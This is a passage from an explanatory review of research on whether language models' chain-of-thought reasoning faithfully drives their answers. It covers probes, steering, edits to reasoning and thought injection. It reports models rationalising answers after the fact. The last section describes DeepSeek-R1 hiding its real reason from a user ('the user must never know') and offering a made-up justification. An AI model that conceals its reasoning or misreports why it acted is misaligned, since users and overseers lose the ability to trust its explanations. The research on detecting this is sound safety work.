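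The asymmetry may be due more to the questions than to the direction of the edit, because the two kinds of edit used different questions. Corrections were only possible where the model had filled in the form wrongly, and those were probably the harder questions. The asymmetry would otherwise be surprising, since after a correction the form and the input point to the same answer. A fairer comparison would make both kinds of edit on questions of equal difficulty.

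Some of the failures may have causes other than models ignoring the form. One small Llama model scored 0% on the table task, where every answer is true or false. Guessing would score far better, so the scoring program probably couldn't parse the model's output. The instructions also told models to count the true items in a rubric, but did not specify how the answers to sub-questions determine the verdict on a claim. Models had to learn this from worked examples.

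Models might also treat an edited form as a mistake in the prompt, so the researchers told them that someone might have altered the form and that they should trust it over everything else. They report limited and inconsistent gains, which is accurate on average, but three of the four largest models improved a lot at checking claims. Under the strongest instruction, Qwen3 32B went from 50% to 76% on the measure that requires both matches, and Llama 3.1 70B went from 59% to 75%. The 235-billion-parameter model dropped to 1%, but its accuracy also fell to zero on a task with two options, which again suggests unreadable output. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B to follow edits raised its score on rubrics from 52% to 73% but barely changed its score on claims.

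### Handing the last step to a tool

The most effective remedy was to have a tool do the final step instead of the model. Somov and colleagues had the model pass the completed form to the tool, which applied the rule and returned the answer. In most cases, the share of answers that matched the original form but not the edited one fell below 3 percentage points. The main exceptions were two small models that had trouble passing a rubric to the tool.

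The paper infers that the original gap was largely computational, meaning the models had struggled to apply the rule. The experiment can't establish this, because a tool closes the gap both by helping a model that can't add up a rubric and by overriding one that would have ignored it. For the code task, the paper itself favors the second explanation, saying that the models had actively bypassed the trace.

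The tool also lowered average accuracy on three of the four tasks, from 49% to 28% on tables, from 40% to 30% on code and from 59% to 50% on claims. Badly formatted tool calls may explain some of the drop. But accuracy would also fall if models had been writing faulty forms and getting the right answer without them, because the tool has to use the form and any faults in it carry over to the answer. A bank that made this change would get decisions that follow from its forms, but it would have to make sure the forms were right.

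The order of the fields also matters. Developers often ask for output as a set of named fields, such as "reasoning" and "answer", and the model writes them from top to bottom. A program that sorts the fields alphabetically would put "answer" first and accidentally turn the reasoning into an after-the-fact explanation. Somov and colleagues always put the form before the answer, so their results don't show how much that order helps. Measuring this would require running the same model with the same fields in both orders.

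### Paths through a knowledge graph

Some systems run a search in software but let the model control the final step. They search a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "Alice is married to Bob". In *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), a language model asked "Who is the child of Alice?" first proposes a sequence of relations to follow, here "married to" and then "father of". Software then searches the graph for matching paths from Alice and finds Alice → Bob → Charlie. Finally, the model reads the question and all the retrieved paths and writes the answer, "Charlie".

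The paper calls this reasoning faithful, mainly in the sense that the paths are grounded in the graph. Every link in a retrieved path exists there, which rules out invented facts at that stage. This doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the path. Luo and colleagues point out that they could have taken the answer directly from the paths by majority vote. They let the model choose instead because some paths are irrelevant, but this also lets it answer from memory.

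A path can lead to the correct answer without being a good reason for it. For training, Luo and colleagues treat any shortest path between the thing in the question and the correct answer as a valid plan. If Alice owns a company that employs Charlie, "owns" followed by "employs" also leads from Alice to Charlie in two steps, but it doesn't show whose child he is.

Two results suggest that the answers depend at least partly on what the search returns. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) cites an experiment in which misleading facts in the graph cut the method's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) from 70% to 38%. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) found that altered questions lowered the method's accuracy, and that giving it predicted paths as it answered recovered most of the loss. Extra training on such paths made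 less than a percentage point of difference, so the improvement came from the paths in the input.

Other models are less consistent. When *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction* replaced the whole section of the graph given to a model, F1 was only 0.068 lower than with no graph, and two of the six models showed no drop. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) changed single links in a small graph and asked two-step questions. Models often ignored the changed link and used what they already knew, and in other cases they relied too heavily on the changed link.

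A correct answer can hide this, because a well-trained model may have memorized the fact that the path was supposed to supply. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore scores each answer by its origin. An answer gets 1 if it comes straight from the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplies candidates and the model chooses among them, and 0 if the model answers from memory. *Reasoning on Graphs* seems to belong in the middle category. But the 0.5 is a convention, and it does not distinguish a model that chose by using the paths from one that had memorized the answer and picked it from the list.

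## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

A model that has memorised an answer may have it ready before it writes any reasoning. The same could be true of a judgement, such as the loan model's "Refuse". Researchers look for the answer in the model's activations to detect this kind of post-hoc rationalisation.

### Probes and steering

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. Suppose a bank runs 500 applications through its model and records the activations at the last token before the reasoning begins. It sorts the recordings by the decision the model eventually wrote, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

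w = (average before "refuse") − (average before "approve")

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. For a new application, the probe measures how closely the activations point in that direction. If its scores predict decisions before the model writes them, the activations already contain information about those decisions.

This doesn't show that the model had already decided. The activations probably also reflect the size of the applicant's debts, and heavy debts make refusal likely. A probe could therefore predict the decision from the debts alone, before the model had weighed them against anything else.

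*Steering* tests whether the information affects what the model does. The researcher adds a multiple of w to the activations x as the model writes:

x′ = x + αw

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets which way the push goes along w. If pushing towards "refuse" turns approvals into refusals, w affects the decision. But any large disturbance can change answers by scrambling the computation, so a good experiment also tries pushes of the same size in random directions at right angles to w. A failure to steer is harder to interpret, because the direction that is best for reading information may not be the best for steering. *ChainSearch* (2026), which used probes to predict whether reasoning would end in a correct answer, gives this caution.

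### Reading answers before the chain of thought

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested both methods on five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, none of them a reasoning model. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each kind, the researchers built probes from 500 questions and tested the probes on another 500.

They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The last column shows how much writing out the reasoning raised accuracy, averaged over the five models:

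| Task | Example | AUC before any reasoning | Gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | A soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 |
| Social judgements | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 |
| Sports | Is "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | Is the black book the leftmost of three? | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 |

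On the first two tasks, the probes predicted the final answers almost perfectly, and reasoning hardly helped on average. The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, and Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out those answers as they write. The sports questions fit this pattern less well, because the probes did well but reasoning helped almost as much as on deduction. A model can evidently have a good first guess on most questions and still need its reasoning for some of them.

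Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering in a random direction, for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, whose answers changed less often under random steering. In the smaller models, strong random steering changed up to about half the answers, as one would expect if the models had started answering at random.

When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning sometimes changed to support it. For example, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times the reasoning stayed correct and the answer contradicted it. One model worked out that a sports car was older than both a jeep and a wagon, then accepted that the sports car was the newest. These contradictions suggest that steering changed the answer without first changing the written reasoning. But in a random sample of 200 steered responses,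 GPT-5-mini classified 108 into a third category, where the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them. These responses look more like damaged reasoning than rationalisation.

Cox and colleagues built the probe from activations before the reasoning, but they steered the model at every token it wrote afterwards. Their experiment therefore shows that the direction affects the answer while the model is writing, but doesn't show that the model's earlier state had already fixed it. They also suggest that the probe detects a general concept such as "implausible" rather than a stored answer.

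They had less success with a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Their probes reached an AUC above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found stronger effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. These models had to decide whether to call a tool, an outside program they can use. Probes predicted the decision before any reasoning was written, with an AUC above 0.9. The early prediction matched the probe's reading at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Some of these predictions may be easy, since the prompt lists the available tools and a probe might only detect whether a suitable one is there.

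At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume, and then set the volume to 100.

This is a clear example of reasoning that changes to fit a decision. But the researchers again kept steering while the model wrote, and one result suggests that the written reasoning affected the decision. With reasoning switched on, steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of the cases where it otherwise would not have, compared with 29% with reasoning switched off. If the reasoning had no effect, switching it off should have made little difference.

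### Models that keep writing

Probes can also follow an answer through a long chain of thought. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. A probe on a single token did little better than chance, so they used one that combines activations from many tokens. At each point in the reasoning they compared three predictions of the final answer:

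- the probe's reading of the activations
- the answer the model gave if they cut the reasoning off and made it choose
- the answer that a second language model thought the text had indicated so far

They call the reasoning *performative* when the first two methods can predict the answer well before the text reveals it.

This happened mostly on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mainly require recall. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the answer had been above 90% since the end of the question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much lower and generally improved together.

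Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty mattered less. Model size also mattered, as the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to the recall questions were close to unpredictable at the start.

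These results show that someone who reads only the text can miss a model's strong early leaning toward an answer. "Performative" also implies that the model is pretending to deliberate, and the evidence for that is weaker. A person who is 90% sure of an answer may still go through the other options, and would not usually write down a percentage. The extra writing contributed little on easy questions, though. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident would have saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

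### Arithmetic worked out on the page

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reached a very different conclusion by studying small algebra problems. A typical problem is to find A, given A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3. They gave the models three worked examples showing how to write the steps, which for this problem end with B = 5, A = 1 + 5 and A = 6.

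The researchers used 10,000 problems to train a separate probe for each variable, layer and token position, which read the variable's single-digit value from the activations. Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, the best probe at a position before the chain of thought identified A only 18% to 26% of the time, and B, which takes one step, 29% to 67% of the time. Once the model was writing its steps, the probes could read both values 93% to 100% of the time, and accuracy rose a few tokens before each number appeared in the text.

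In another version, the problem included a third variable that the answer didn't require. In Qwen2.5-7B, no probe could read its value more than 44% of the time. The model seems to have computed only the values required for the answer, and only when it needed them.

Kudo and colleagues then copied activations from one problem into another, a method called *activation patching*. If the answer switches to the other problem's answer, the copied activations affected it. Copying activations from the written steps, especially the last few, often switched the final answer, while copying them from the question had little effect.

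This is good evidence that the models used their steps, but the experiment's design made that likely. The researchers kept the written steps fixed while they patched, so the text already contained "A = 1 + 5" when the model gave its answer. The model could get the answer from that line without going back to the question. The worked examples also set the form of the reasoning, so the result may not carry over to the looser reasoning that models usually write.

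Kudo and colleagues' results conflict with those of Cox and colleagues mostly because the tasks differ. A model can recognise an iPhone at Iwo Jima as an anachronism while it reads the sentence, but it has to combine two sums to find A. Kudo and colleagues point out that the earlier probes also did poorly on logical deduction, the task most like their own. So in both studies, probes can read answers early when the model can reach them at once, but mostly not when it needs intermediate steps.

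Models differ in which problems they can solve before writing any reasoning. DeepSeek V3, for example, solved some of Brauer and colleagues' three-step problems without writing any steps. Larger models may therefore settle some answers early that smaller models can reach only by writing out the steps.

### What forced answers miss

Researchers without access to activations can stop the reasoning partway and ask for an answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model tested this way was right 14% of the time after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the whole chain. Of the questions it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4% correctly after the first step. The answer seems to form gradually, but the model may instead have it early and have trouble stating it.

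Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared two ways of getting an answer from the same unfinished reasoning. They cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 500 mathematics problems after the first 10%. In one test, they let the model continue freely eight times and counted the answer as recovered if at least six attempts were right. In the other, they added words such as "Therefore, the final answer is" to make it answer at once. The model recovered the answer on 70% of the problems when it continued freely, but was right on only 34% when it had to answer at once.

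One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight free continuations got this right, but the forced answer was 50. Another was to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))) for f(x) = 2ˣ, which is 256. The forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications of f. In both cases the forced answer seems to be part of an unfinished calculation.

The wording of the demand mattered too. In a smaller test at the same 10% point, five different wordings gave accuracies between 5% and 41%. A forced-answer score therefore partly measures how well the model copes with the interruption. A correct forced answer is decent evidence that the model can already reach the answer, but a wrong one is weak evidence that it can't. Boppana and colleagues found a similar problem in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, where the probe pulled ahead of forced answers as the reasoning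 went on. (Kudo and colleagues used probes, so this doesn't affect their result.)

Wang and Zhu go further, claiming that the model already knows the answer before it can state it. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a free continuation lets the model keep reasoning. In a check on 100 problems, continuations from the 10% point averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the reasoning the researchers had cut off. In a separate comparison on problems the model could solve, it was right 89.0% of the time when it continued from that point, and 87.6% when the researchers took a majority vote over eight fresh attempts. The first tenth of the reasoning added almost nothing to accuracy, so at 10% they mainly detected that the model could solve the problem if it had room to write.

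### Can the reasoning overturn a first guess?

Even if a model has formed an answer early, that answer may be only a first guess. The reasoning is post-hoc rationalisation if it cannot change the answer, but in several of these studies it sometimes changed it.

One of Boppana and colleagues' recall questions was about what a line of code prints in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first leaned towards the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer was 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38, the model took the version number into account, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Anyone who had treated the answer as settled at 90% would have recorded the wrong one.

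In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on the recall questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and stayed there. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were less than half as common per step in those traces as in the others (0.020 against 0.045). Boppana and colleagues interpret these moments as signs of genuine uncertainty. The difference broadly supports that interpretation, but the confident traces also contained some of these moments, and the researchers found no consistent link between when they occurred and when the probe's reading changed.

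Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence after which a reasoning model's answer stops changing. They asked for an answer after every sentence and found that confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single point. The jump came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning in GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the task, and only 13% to 23% of the way through in a Gemma 4 model. Confidence changed little after that, although the models often kept hedging and rechecking. Before the jump, GPT-OSS 20B often gave one or more other answers, with an average probability of 0.69, and then dropped them.

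They report that the timing depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, which seems to conflict with the findings of Boppana and colleagues. But they excluded every problem that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and early settlement is most likely on those problems. Their method also relies on forced answers, and they acknowledge that forcing an answer may lead a model to commit to one when it would otherwise have kept reasoning.

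Late changes can also make an answer worse. Wang and Zhu found 29 problems that Qwen3-8B got wrong with its full reasoning but right when they stopped it early. In each case, the model first reached the correct answer in its full reasoning and then replaced it.

How firmly a model holds its first guess seems to matter. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took the probability P(Aᵢ | Q) that a model gave to each of n options before reasoning, and measured its uncertainty as

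H = −(1 / log n) · Σ P(Aᵢ | Q) log P(Aᵢ | Q)

H is 0 when the model is certain of one option and 1 when it finds all of them equally likely. On commonsense questions, Mistral-7B tended to stay right or stay wrong when H was low, and its answers changed more often when H was high. When H was low, it also wrote shorter reasoning that explained its preferred option and said less about why the others were wrong. These are correlations, but they held for confident mistakes as well as correct answers, so easy questions alone don't explain them. On algebra word problems, where first guesses were poor, reasoning raised the three models' accuracy by 13 to 28 percentage points.

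Cox and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether an early answer is fixed. They took answers that their models had got right and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed, so the models could usually give the same answer without the reasoning. Then they replaced it with similar reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer. On anachronisms, where the probes had predicted the answers almost perfectly, between 52% and 78% of the answers changed, so the reasoning could still change an answer the models already had.

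Settling on an answer early is therefore good evidence that a model did not need its reasoning on an easy question, but weaker evidence that the reasoning could not have mattered. It also does not show whether the stated reasons are true, and none of these studies tested this for the answers that models settled on without steering.

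## Does changing the reasoning change the answer?

A researcher can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by editing that reasoning and having the model answer again. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tried four kinds of edit on the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model. In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%.

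- *Cutting the reasoning short.* The researchers kept only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and asked for an answer each time. If the answer is already the same after one sentence, the model may have settled on it before writing the rest.
- *Inserting a mistake.* A second model rewrote one sentence with an error, and the tested model continued from there. When 24% became 20% in the TV problem, the model went on to calculate 6%. That was not an option, so it chose 4.67%. (The right answer, 7.2%, was slightly nearer.)
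- *Paraphrasing.* A model that could not see the question reworded the start of the reasoning, and the tested model wrote the rest. If the original wording carried a hidden code, accuracy should fall.
- *Replacing the reasoning with dots.* If dots helped as much as words, the benefit would come from the extra computation and not from what the text says.

Each edit can rule out one way of being unfaithful, so a model could pass all four tests and still misdescribe what it did. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to know how the model reached its answers.

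Dots did not raise accuracy, although some newer models do benefit from them. Paraphrasing made almost no difference, so a code in the wording probably wasn't responsible for the gains. The other two edits gave very different results from task to task. For these, the researchers plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning the model received, and measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means that the edit never changed the answer:

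| Task | Cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
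| Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| School science, harder | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| School science, easier | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model answered differently with its reasoning than without it more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. The logic questions show that a model's answers can depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning hardly improves their accuracy.

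Lanham and colleagues also compared how often models of different sizes gave a different answer with reasoning than without it. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, answers changed less often in larger models and on easier sums. These measurements show only that larger models needed the reasoning less. Lanham and colleagues describe this as larger models reasoning less faithfully, though they also say that reasoning produced after the conclusion can be faithful.

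### The line that states the answer

The last sentence of the reasoning usually states the answer, so cutting the reasoning short also removes text the model could copy. On the algebra problems, the answers the model gave from shortened reasoning rarely matched its final answer until the last two sentences. The model may still have been working out the problem up to that point, or it may have needed a stated answer to copy.

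Garcia, in *The Last Word Often Wins*, separated these possibilities using worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia put errors into the first, middle or last third of each solution and asked Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, for the answer. The model was right 97% of the time with intact solutions, and errors in the first or middle third made no real difference. Errors in the last third cut its accuracy to 21%. Most of that drop seems to come from the answer line rather than the steps before it, because when Garcia deleted the line and kept everything else, errors in the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

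A second experiment varied the solution and the answer line separately. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer, in %:

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | 99 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

Whether the steps were right hardly mattered when the answer line was correct. Correct steps helped when the answer line was wrong, but the models still gave the wrong answer more often than not.

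Larger models seem less affected by a wrong last line in their reasoning. Qwen 2.5-7B never answered correctly when given correct steps with a wrong last line, while the 32-billion-parameter version answered correctly 94% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the smaller model was given a more forceful wrong line.

The models in these experiments were also reading finished solutions that someone else had written, so the results may not show how a model uses reasoning while writing it. Garcia draws the same distinction.

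The last part of a solution does not always matter most. Garcia also built 60 problems whose solutions set out the key quantities early and did not restate the answer at the end. For Phi-3-mini, errors in the first third of these solutions cut accuracy from 80% to 3%, while errors in the last third cut it only to 70%. A sensible test would therefore look for an answer line, try errors at every position, and check how often the model can answer from the question alone, as Garcia recommends. Lanham and colleagues' mistake test is less vulnerable to the problem, because the model writes its own ending after the error.

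### Removing one sentence at a time

Another approach is to delete a single sentence and leave the rest in place. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with 16 models, including several commercial ones whose weights are private. They define two quantities:

necessity = the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer

sufficiency = the share of sentences that bring back the original answer when the model sees only that sentence and the question

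On GSM8K, necessity was 91% and 93% for two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and 88% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. It was 4% for the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3.2, 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9% for GPT-5.4. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps, and that most other models write decorative reasoning. Both the low figures and the high ones have serious problems.

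The low figures may reflect repetition in the reasoning. One film review read "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences that all pointed to a negative verdict. If one is deleted, the model can still draw on the other four and on the review in the prompt. The answer could therefore stay the same whether the model had used all five sentences or none of them.

Basu and Chakraborty's answer to this objection gets an inequality backwards. They say that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, each enough by itself, necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity on film reviews was 0.1%, so they infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the bound implies that k is at most 1,000. Two routes would be enough to explain the result, because whichever sentence the experimenter removes, the model can still reach the answer by the other route.

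The high figures are suspicious for a different reason. When o4-mini received a film review and one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, although random guessing between the two possible verdicts would have matched it about half the time. Shuffling the sentences supposedly changed the verdict in 91% of cases. Many replies were probably empty, cut off or unreadable to the scoring program, which then counted them as changed answers.

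The two DeepSeek-R1 imitators have the same problem. Given a grade-school problem and one sentence of reasoning, they recovered their answer only 6% or 7% of the time, though models like these can usually solve such problems from scratch. The paper also reports that fixing a scoring error in a different task, news classification, lowered Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Without a check of the raw replies, the figures above 90% are weak evidence that nearly every sentence mattered.

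A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. Basu and Chakraborty wrote film reviews with either one clue or conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B, necessity was 3% to 18% with one clue and 28% to 35% with conflicting clues. This is consistent with the idea that a sentence matters more when the others don't repeat its point.

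Researchers can also deal with redundancy by testing each step in more than one setting. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "True Thinking Score" that does this. According to Basu and Chakraborty, the score averages the size of a step's effect when the surrounding reasoning is intact and when it has been disturbed. For the applicant who fails both a bank's debt check and its income check, removing the debt check may change the decision once the income check is disturbed. The debt check would then score above zero, whereas researchers who only removed it with the income check intact would conclude that it was decorative.

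### Measuring confidence

An edit can also make a model less sure of its answer without changing it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measured the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token. They first calculated how far the correct answer led its closest rival:

LD = (highest score for a correct token − highest score for any other token) / S

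S is the typical spread of the model's scores, which makes different models easier to compare. Then they corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and calculated how much of the lead was lost:

NLDD = 100 × (LD before the edit − LD after the edit) / |LD before the edit|

NLDD stands for *normalised logit difference decay*. A value of 0 means the edit made no difference, 100 means it eliminated the correct answer's lead, and a negative value means it made the model more confident in the correct answer.

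Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On GSM8K, where a typical edit changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", the average was 97 for Llama 3.1, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61 for Gemma 2. On logic puzzles about made-up creatures, the average was 21 for Llama, 84 for DeepSeek-Coder and −52 for Gemma. Gemma got 99% of these puzzles right, and Ye and colleagues conclude that its reasoning on them was a post-hoc rationalisation.

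That conclusion may be right, but the edits themselves could have pushed Gemma towards the correct answer. One of the paper's examples replaces "Every wumpus is a zumpus" with "No wumpus is a zumpus". If the question is whether Sam the zumpus is a wumpus, and the correct answer is no, the false rule supports it. (The other two models lost confidence on the same kind of puzzle, so this could explain only part of the result.)

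Ye and colleagues' main claim is that reasoning has a "horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through, after which further steps have little effect or even do harm. They locate the horizon at the step where corruption does the most damage. But that step falls within the range for only three of the nine combinations of model and task. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on the logic puzzles, it was the last of 16 steps, so there was nothing after it.

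Even where late steps had little effect, they weren't necessarily rationalisations. Suppose a problem asks what someone earns by selling 9 eggs at $2 each, and the model writes "9 × 2 = 18" in step 5 and restates the result in steps 6 to 8. An error in step 7 may not change the final answer because step 5 has already supplied it. Ye and colleagues recognise that a low score can mean either that the model didn't rely on a step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

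### Errors on easy and hard questions

The three creature-puzzle scores show that models can differ sharply on one task. Jia and Mu, in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested one model on many tasks. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error in one step, deleted the steps after it and made the model continue. The model could carry on as if the error weren't there, point it out and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

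| Questions | Accuracy without edits (%) | Followed the error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The model followed the error more often on questions that were harder for it. The automatic scoring somewhat exaggerates this trend. In a random sample of the hardest set, human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the paper's labels. The order of the three sets was the same under human annotation, with 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K.

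The first comparison also used different types of error on different datasets, with changed numbers in GSM8K and misleading sentences in the others. Jia and Mu tested the missing combinations, and difficulty mattered for both types. Gemma followed numerical errors 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on a hard arithmetic task. For misleading sentences, the figures were 6.5% and 18.6%.

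In a regression in the paper, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation. This figure is less decisive than it sounds because it leaves out the variation the regression could not explain. On the hard arithmetic task, the kind of error still made a difference of 46 percentage points.

It is less clear why models follow errors on hard questions. They may need their written steps to store intermediate results, as with the order of the cups. But within MMLU, Gemma followed errors most often on "global facts" (53.7%), where questions about world statistics don't require long calculations, and least often on high-school psychology (7.5%). The model may not know these statistics and so accept a sentence that states one confidently. Its answer would still depend on the text, but more because it accepted a claim than because it used the steps to work out the answer.

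When the model avoided the error, it is hard to tell whether it silently ignored the error or openly corrected it. An AI judge sorted these cases, but the share it classified as ignored ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions.

Counting only final answers doesn't distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that writes "wait, that's wrong" and recalculates, because the answer stays the same in both cases. Jia and Mu found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed errors only 3% to 17% of the time, and they suggest that it had learned to check its own work. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) measures recovery by starting a model's reasoning with an unhelpful thought, letting the model continue, and comparing its accuracy with that of an undisturbed run.

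### Text the model would not have written

An edited chain of thought may be unlike anything the model would produce, so the model's reaction to it may be weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use. Jia and Mu acknowledge that this applies to their own edits, one of which included the claim that the answer was "clearly" the Golgi apparatus. They reply that models do encounter wrong steps they didn't write, in search results, tool outputs and the work of other AI agents. This justifies the experiment as a test of how models handle such material, but doesn't show that they treat their own reasoning the same way.

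Even harmless-looking text can change a model's answers. When Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B put the wrong sign on 94 of 100 answers. Someone who compared only the accuracy scores might have concluded that the model needed the answer line.

One partial remedy is to write the insertion in the model's own voice and place it where the model normally reasons. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, call this Thought Injection. They asked three reasoning models for lists that nearly always contain a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a first-person thought about leaving that item out. The "extreme" version of the thought gave hatred of humans as the reason, while the "plausible" version said, for example, that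 pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Afterwards they asked the model why it had left the item out.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the item with no inserted thought (%) | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Included it after the extreme thought (%) | 26.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Included it after the plausible thought (%) | 43.6 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Gave the extreme thought as the reason when asked (%) | 5.1 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
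| Gave the plausible thought as the reason when asked (%) | 35.3 | 70.9 | 14.2 |

The upper part of the table shows that text in the reasoning can change the answer. But "I must avoid Einstein" is more like an instruction than a step in an argument, so we can't infer from this result how much an ordinary step affects the answer.

Hao and colleagues describe the lowest figures as systematic concealment. The models usually gave other reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its private reasoning that it had left Einstein out because it resented humanity, and that "the user must never know". It then gave the user an academic justification. A reader would have learned the reason from the trace but not from the later explanation.

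The setup probably encouraged the model not to disclose its thinking. In the sample conversations, a system message told the model that its thinking was private and that the user could not see it without permission. The model may have been following that message.

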